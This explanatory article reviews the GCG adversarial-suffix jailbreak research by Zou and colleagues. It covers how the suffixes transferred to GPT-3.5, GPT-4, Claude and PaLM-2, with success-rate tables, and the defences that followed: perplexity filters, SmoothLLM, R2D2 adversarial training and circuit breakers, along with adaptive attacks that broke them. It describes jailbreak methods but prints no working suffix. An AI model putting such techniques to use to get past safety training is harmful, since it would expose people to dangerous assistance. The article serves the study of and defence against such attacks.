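The team had not set out to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the researchers were discussing their success against Meta's open model, and to their surprise it worked.

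For a systematic test, the researchers built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna together with another open chatbot, Guanaco. They also joined the three into one long suffix, then tried the suffixes on 388 behaviours.

| Target | Request alone | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Long suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
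| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, which represents an attacker who can keep trying. With one short suffix, the best rate was 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. The long suffix did worse on GPT-4 because the model more often failed to understand the input and asked what the user meant.

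Scoring for PaLM-2, a Google model, was even more lenient. Its replies varied from run to run, so the researchers checked eight and counted a success if any complied. In the last column, that allows up to 32 attempts per request.

Zou and colleagues give slightly different figures in their running text, with rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the introduction, and 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4 in a later passage. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* repeated the later figures as if they applied to any one suffix, although the single-suffix rates in the table are far lower.

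### How much the transfer results prove

Zou and colleagues compared their findings with image classifiers, where attacks have persisted through a decade of work on defences. They wrote that developers almost never use the best defences because they are slow, reduce ordinary accuracy and cover only a narrow range of attacks. They therefore doubted the usual approach to chatbots, which is to train a model that can produce harmful content and repair it afterwards, and urged the field to consider alternatives.

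Their results support this only in part. GPT-4 resisted the suffixes better than GPT-3.5 did, and Claude 2 resisted nearly all of them, so newer models might have been getting safer. The high rate on GPT-3.5 may also be a special case, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy (one trained on its outputs) than between unrelated models. In a set of slides about the work, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) called Vicuna an unintended surrogate for ChatGPT.

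Zou and colleagues accepted the point about Vicuna and used it to answer the one about newer models. If Vicuna is a good stand-in for GPT-3.5, the lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 may only mean that the attack used a poor stand-in for those models. They proposed training open models on the outputs of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer improved. In a partial test, suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success against a group of black-box models, but that average does not show whether Claude itself became easier to attack. Angell, Brinkmann and He later confirmed on open models that training the source model on a target's harmless answers makes attacks transfer better (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025).

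Distillation cannot easily explain everything, since PaLM-2 and Claude 1 also complied often. In *Researchers find a way to easily bypass guardrails on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) of Fortune wrote that Google might have used ChatGPT data to train its chatbot Bard, which ran on PaLM-2, but Google firmly denied this. Kolter thinks the most likely cause is that all these models learned from similar internet text. That text may contain patterns that mean nothing to people but help a model make predictions, and models trained on it could all respond to the same odd strings. This was still a hypothesis in December 2023.

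Some of the suffixes contained readable phrases, including one that resembled a jailbreak people had already found by hand. Kolter took this as a hopeful sign because it suggested that there may be fewer effective strings than the size of the vocabulary implies.

Claude 2 is the hardest case for the researchers' view. They noted that a content filter may have blocked some attacks, but the filter ran in Claude's chat interface and not in the API, the interface for programmers. The researchers set Claude's sampling parameters, which suggests that they used the API, so the filter probably explains little of the low 2.1% success rate. Their stronger reply was that they could still get Claude 2 to comply by combining a suffix with some manual work. Kolter argued that a good enough automated search should do at least as well as a person, so the low rate reflected a weakness in their search. Their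 success with manual work shows that Claude 2 could be broken, but the evidence is anecdotal and includes no success rate.

Anthropic had trained both Claude 1 and Claude 2 with constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. As Kahn pointed out, the difference between them may therefore come from some other change. A white-box attack on Claude 2 would have been a much better test, but outside researchers did not have the weights it requires. Refusal training failed to stop GCG on the models whose weights they did have, even Llama 2.

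### Disclosure and reception

The researchers shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned of the methods earlier in the week of publication.

Zou and colleagues released the full method and code but only some of the suffixes. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had appeared before, and that any determined team could develop them. The researchers expected little additional harm in the short term because handmade jailbreaks were already common. In the university's announcement, Fredrikson said the greater concern was that attackers might hijack future systems that act without human supervision. The slides for Wang, Zou and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs* likewise describe publication as a way to raise awareness before developers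 rush to build such systems.

The companies responded in general terms. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told Metz that the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was more work to do. OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important safeguards into Bard and would keep improving them. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it builds safeguards.

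The paper also added to a dispute over whether companies should release model weights. Kahn called the findings a serious blow to open-source AI. The Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, described the attack in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* as another risk created by Meta's decision to release Llama 2. The suffixes in the transfer tests, however, came from Vicuna and Guanaco. Kolter and Fredrikson disagreed with the case against open weights, and told Kahn they could not have found the weakness without open models. Kolter said that keeping all models closed would leave such attacks to governments and other well-funded groups and shut out the academics who might find a defence.

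Blocking the published suffixes was easier than removing the weakness. On the day the paper came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that one of them still worked on ChatGPT. About a week later, Popular Science wrote that many of the examples had stopped working. Zou, Wang and colleagues had predicted on the project's web page that some exact strings would soon fail, but they thought it unclear whether companies could ever fully fix the underlying problem. Kolter told Metz that anyone could quickly generate as many new attacks as they wanted.

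By December, Kolter believed that the companies had done little in response to the disclosure except filter out the exact string from news coverage. He also said that about two months earlier, the attacks had stopped working for a time on ChatGPT, which would begin to answer and then break off. He guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use. In the same talk, he added a suffix to a request that the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT normally refused, and the model complied on the first try.

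## How companies and researchers responded, and how the defences held up

Filtering out a published suffix is easy, but the search program can find another. Researchers and companies have since tried broader defences. Some screen the text going into or out of a model, some compare its answers across altered copies of a prompt, and some retrain the model.

### Filters

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, which makes them easy to spot. A perplexity filter measures how poorly a language model predicts each prompt and rejects those that look least like normal writing. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues found that such a filter cut GCG's success rate to nearly zero. Against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and refines readable jailbreaks for another, the filter cut the success rate by only 32% across four models.

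Developers can also train a second model to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering as the most widely used defence in deployed systems. Filtering doesn't change the chatbot's weights, but it requires running another model and blocks some innocent requests. A filter on answers can also fail if the jailbroken model encodes its answer.

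In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested four trained filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against the fourth. Many of the hidden instructions looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless messages. The researchers still consider filters useful as one layer of protection, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

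### SmoothLLM

Changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix usually stops it from working, and the SmoothLLM defence exploits this. Eric Wong, who had worked on adversarial training at CMU, helped develop SmoothLLM at the University of Pennsylvania. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate test labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers with the majority label.

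When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of a prompt and randomly replaced characters in them, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. SmoothLLM needs no access to the weights, so it works with closed models. However, N copies take N times as much computation, and the changed characters make ordinary prompts harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because a readable request can still be understood with a few typing errors.

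Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee for SmoothLLM. If each altered copy has a chance α of defeating the attack, the chance that at least half of the N copies do so is

P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3 it succeeds only 15% of the time, so voting helps only if most altered copies already defeat the attack.

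To calculate α, the researchers assumed that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so the defence almost always succeeds if k is small.

The certificate for images uses vote shares measured on the actual input and covers every change within a stated ℓ2 radius, however the attacker found it. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the suffix fails after k changes, and an attacker can look for suffixes that withstand more. Robey and colleagues tested this by running GCG on a simplified version of the defence. The resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, though this result covers only one search method.

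### Adversarial training against GCG

*HarmBench*, whose authors include Zou and Wang, also introduced R2D2, which applies adversarial training to language models. The main obstacle was time, because GCG took about 20 minutes to build one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them throughout training, an idea Mazeika and colleagues took from fast adversarial training for images.

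In each of 500 rounds, the program picks eight prompts from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model, then updates the model's weights. The update makes the model less likely to begin its reply with the opening the attack targets and more likely to give a fixed refusal. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Building eight suffixes from scratch in every round would have taken about a week on the same hardware.

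GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

### Circuit breakers

R2D2 trains a model how to respond to attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues instead tried to disrupt the internal process that produces a harmful answer. The team came from CMU, the Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan AI, a security company that Fredrikson co-founded and runs. They reasoned that a successful jailbreak must produce a harmful answer whatever the prompt looks like, so a defence aimed at the answer would not need to anticipate each attack.

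As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers called representations. The method changes these representations for harmful text and preserves them for everything else, using two sets of training examples:

- The circuit breaker set contains harmful text. For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers, so that training would cover what happens after a jailbreak gets past the refusal.
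- The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. For Llama-3, it also contains examples of proper refusals.

The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy through a small set of added weights. On harmful text, it compares the two models' representations, r_old and r_new, using the rerouting loss

L_reroute = max( 0, cos(r_old, r_new) )

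The cosine is 1 when r_old and r_new point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if r_old were (3, 4), an unchanged r_new would give a loss of 1, and an r_new of (4, −3) would give a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes the new representation away from the old direction until they are at right angles. Going further doesn't reduce the loss, because the maximum with zero keeps it from falling below 0. This is intended to make the model refuse or produce incoherent text instead of finishing the harmful answer.

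On the retain set, the program measures the straight-line distance between the two representations:

L_retain = ‖ r_old − r_new ‖₂

Keeping this distance small preserves the model's normal behaviour. Each training step minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. At the start, all the weight is on the rerouting loss, and it shifts gradually until the two losses have equal weight at the end.

The table shows attack success rates on harmful requests from *HarmBench*, along with scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability.

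| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (higher is better) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Request alone | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Start of the answer supplied by the attacker | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
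| Attack on the input's numerical representation | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used to train it, but much worse against most of the others. On Llama-3, three attacks that need more access than an ordinary chat window gives account for two-thirds of the original model's average attack success rate. Without those three, circuit breakers still reduce the average from 17.8% to 2.4%.

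The MT-Bench scores probably overstate how much R2D2 reduces chat performance. The 7.60 is the score of a finished chat model, whereas Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral, which had no chat training. In their own tests, the same chat model scored only 6.5, against 6.0 for R2D2, and even that smaller gap may partly reflect differences in chat training. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's refusal rate on a sample of real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, a drawback that MT-Bench does not show.

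Zou and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations, so their results do not cover attacks that build up over several messages. They also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because Zou and Fredrikson did the work at Gray Swan, an AI security company that Kolter advised.

### Retests with stronger attacks

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% success against both circuit-breaker models by attacking the input's numerical representation. They consider this threat model unrealistically strong for closed systems. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% against circuit breakers using text prompts, and exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences they tested. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with access to more than 30 published attack methods designed stronger ones.

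A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. A fixed set tests only whether a defence stops attacks that people have already found, often on other models. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds.

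Testers should therefore try several kinds of adaptive attack, including attacks by people. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while entrants in a public contest collectively succeeded in all of them. *Claudini* proposes also testing every new defence against attacks designed by AI agents.

Scoring can also be unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers a tester generates could change measured success rates by up to 30%. In the SmoothLLM experiments, the scoring program sometimes counted a reply as a jailbreak when the model had only responded that the garbled prompt made no sense.

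Defences that failed the retests may still make attacks slower or more expensive. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

### GCG on newer models

The original GCG method has had mixed results on newer models. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used it to build universal suffixes from 25 harmful requests. They scored the answers from 0, for a refusal or harmless reply, to 1, for full and specific compliance. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.281 on new requests. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.049 and 0.026 on the requests used to build the suffix, and about the same on new ones.

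The Qwen models did comply, but they wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness, which GCG's loss does not penalise.

The Qwen models resisted GCG, but other attacks sometimes worked on them, so these low scores do not show that the models are robust in general. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying, scored 0.286 on the smaller model and 0.240 on the larger. Those figures are not directly comparable with the GCG results because they come from a different set of requests and count the best of three tries. Translating the requests and adding a role-playing instruction scored 0.150 and 0.337 respectively.

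The low GCG scores may reflect a weak search, as low scores did for the attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2023. Orgad and colleagues used GCG as one of eight jailbreaks in a study of how models produce harmful answers, so they had little reason to look for its strongest version. Better search methods of the same kind already exist, including those in *Claudini*.

### Effects on industry

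The clearest commercial result of the CMU work is Gray Swan. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that the company tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Since September 2024 it has also run the Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting AI systems to break their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest in October 2026. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) puts the number of participants at more than 15,000, but Kahn explains that a similar figure counts people in the Arena's chat channel, so fewer may have competed.

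Fredrikson told Kahn that skilled participants in the first contest could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and that the large companies have since made their models much more robust. He is well placed to know this, though these companies are also his customers.

OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024 and the following month named him chair of the board's safety and security committee, which oversees the safety of its models. When it announced his appointment, OpenAI mentioned his research on bypassing safeguards with automated methods. This links the appointment to the 2023 paper, but it does not show that the paper changed how OpenAI protects its models.

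Other companies' safeguards use similar ideas, but that alone doesn't show that this research influenced them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, are filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what a model may discuss. Anthropic tested them specifically against universal jailbreaks. Participants found none in an estimated 3,000 hours of testing, but one was found in a public demonstration that February. A version published in January 2026 saves computation by running a light check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It also reads the model's internal representations. Zou and colleagues had tried this in 2024 as an alternative to altering the representations.

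*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an automated in-house system that attacks OpenAI's models so that the company can harden them against prompt injection. This resembles adversarial training, but companies had tested their models with human attackers before the 2023 paper, and automating that work was a natural next step.

Safeguards still vary widely between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in this test. A better-funded or more inventive attacker might still get past them.

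In the November 2026 figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt on newer models would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in such results, since it sells testing to the developers of both models. An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may block an account after repeated failures, so the actual risk could be higher or lower.
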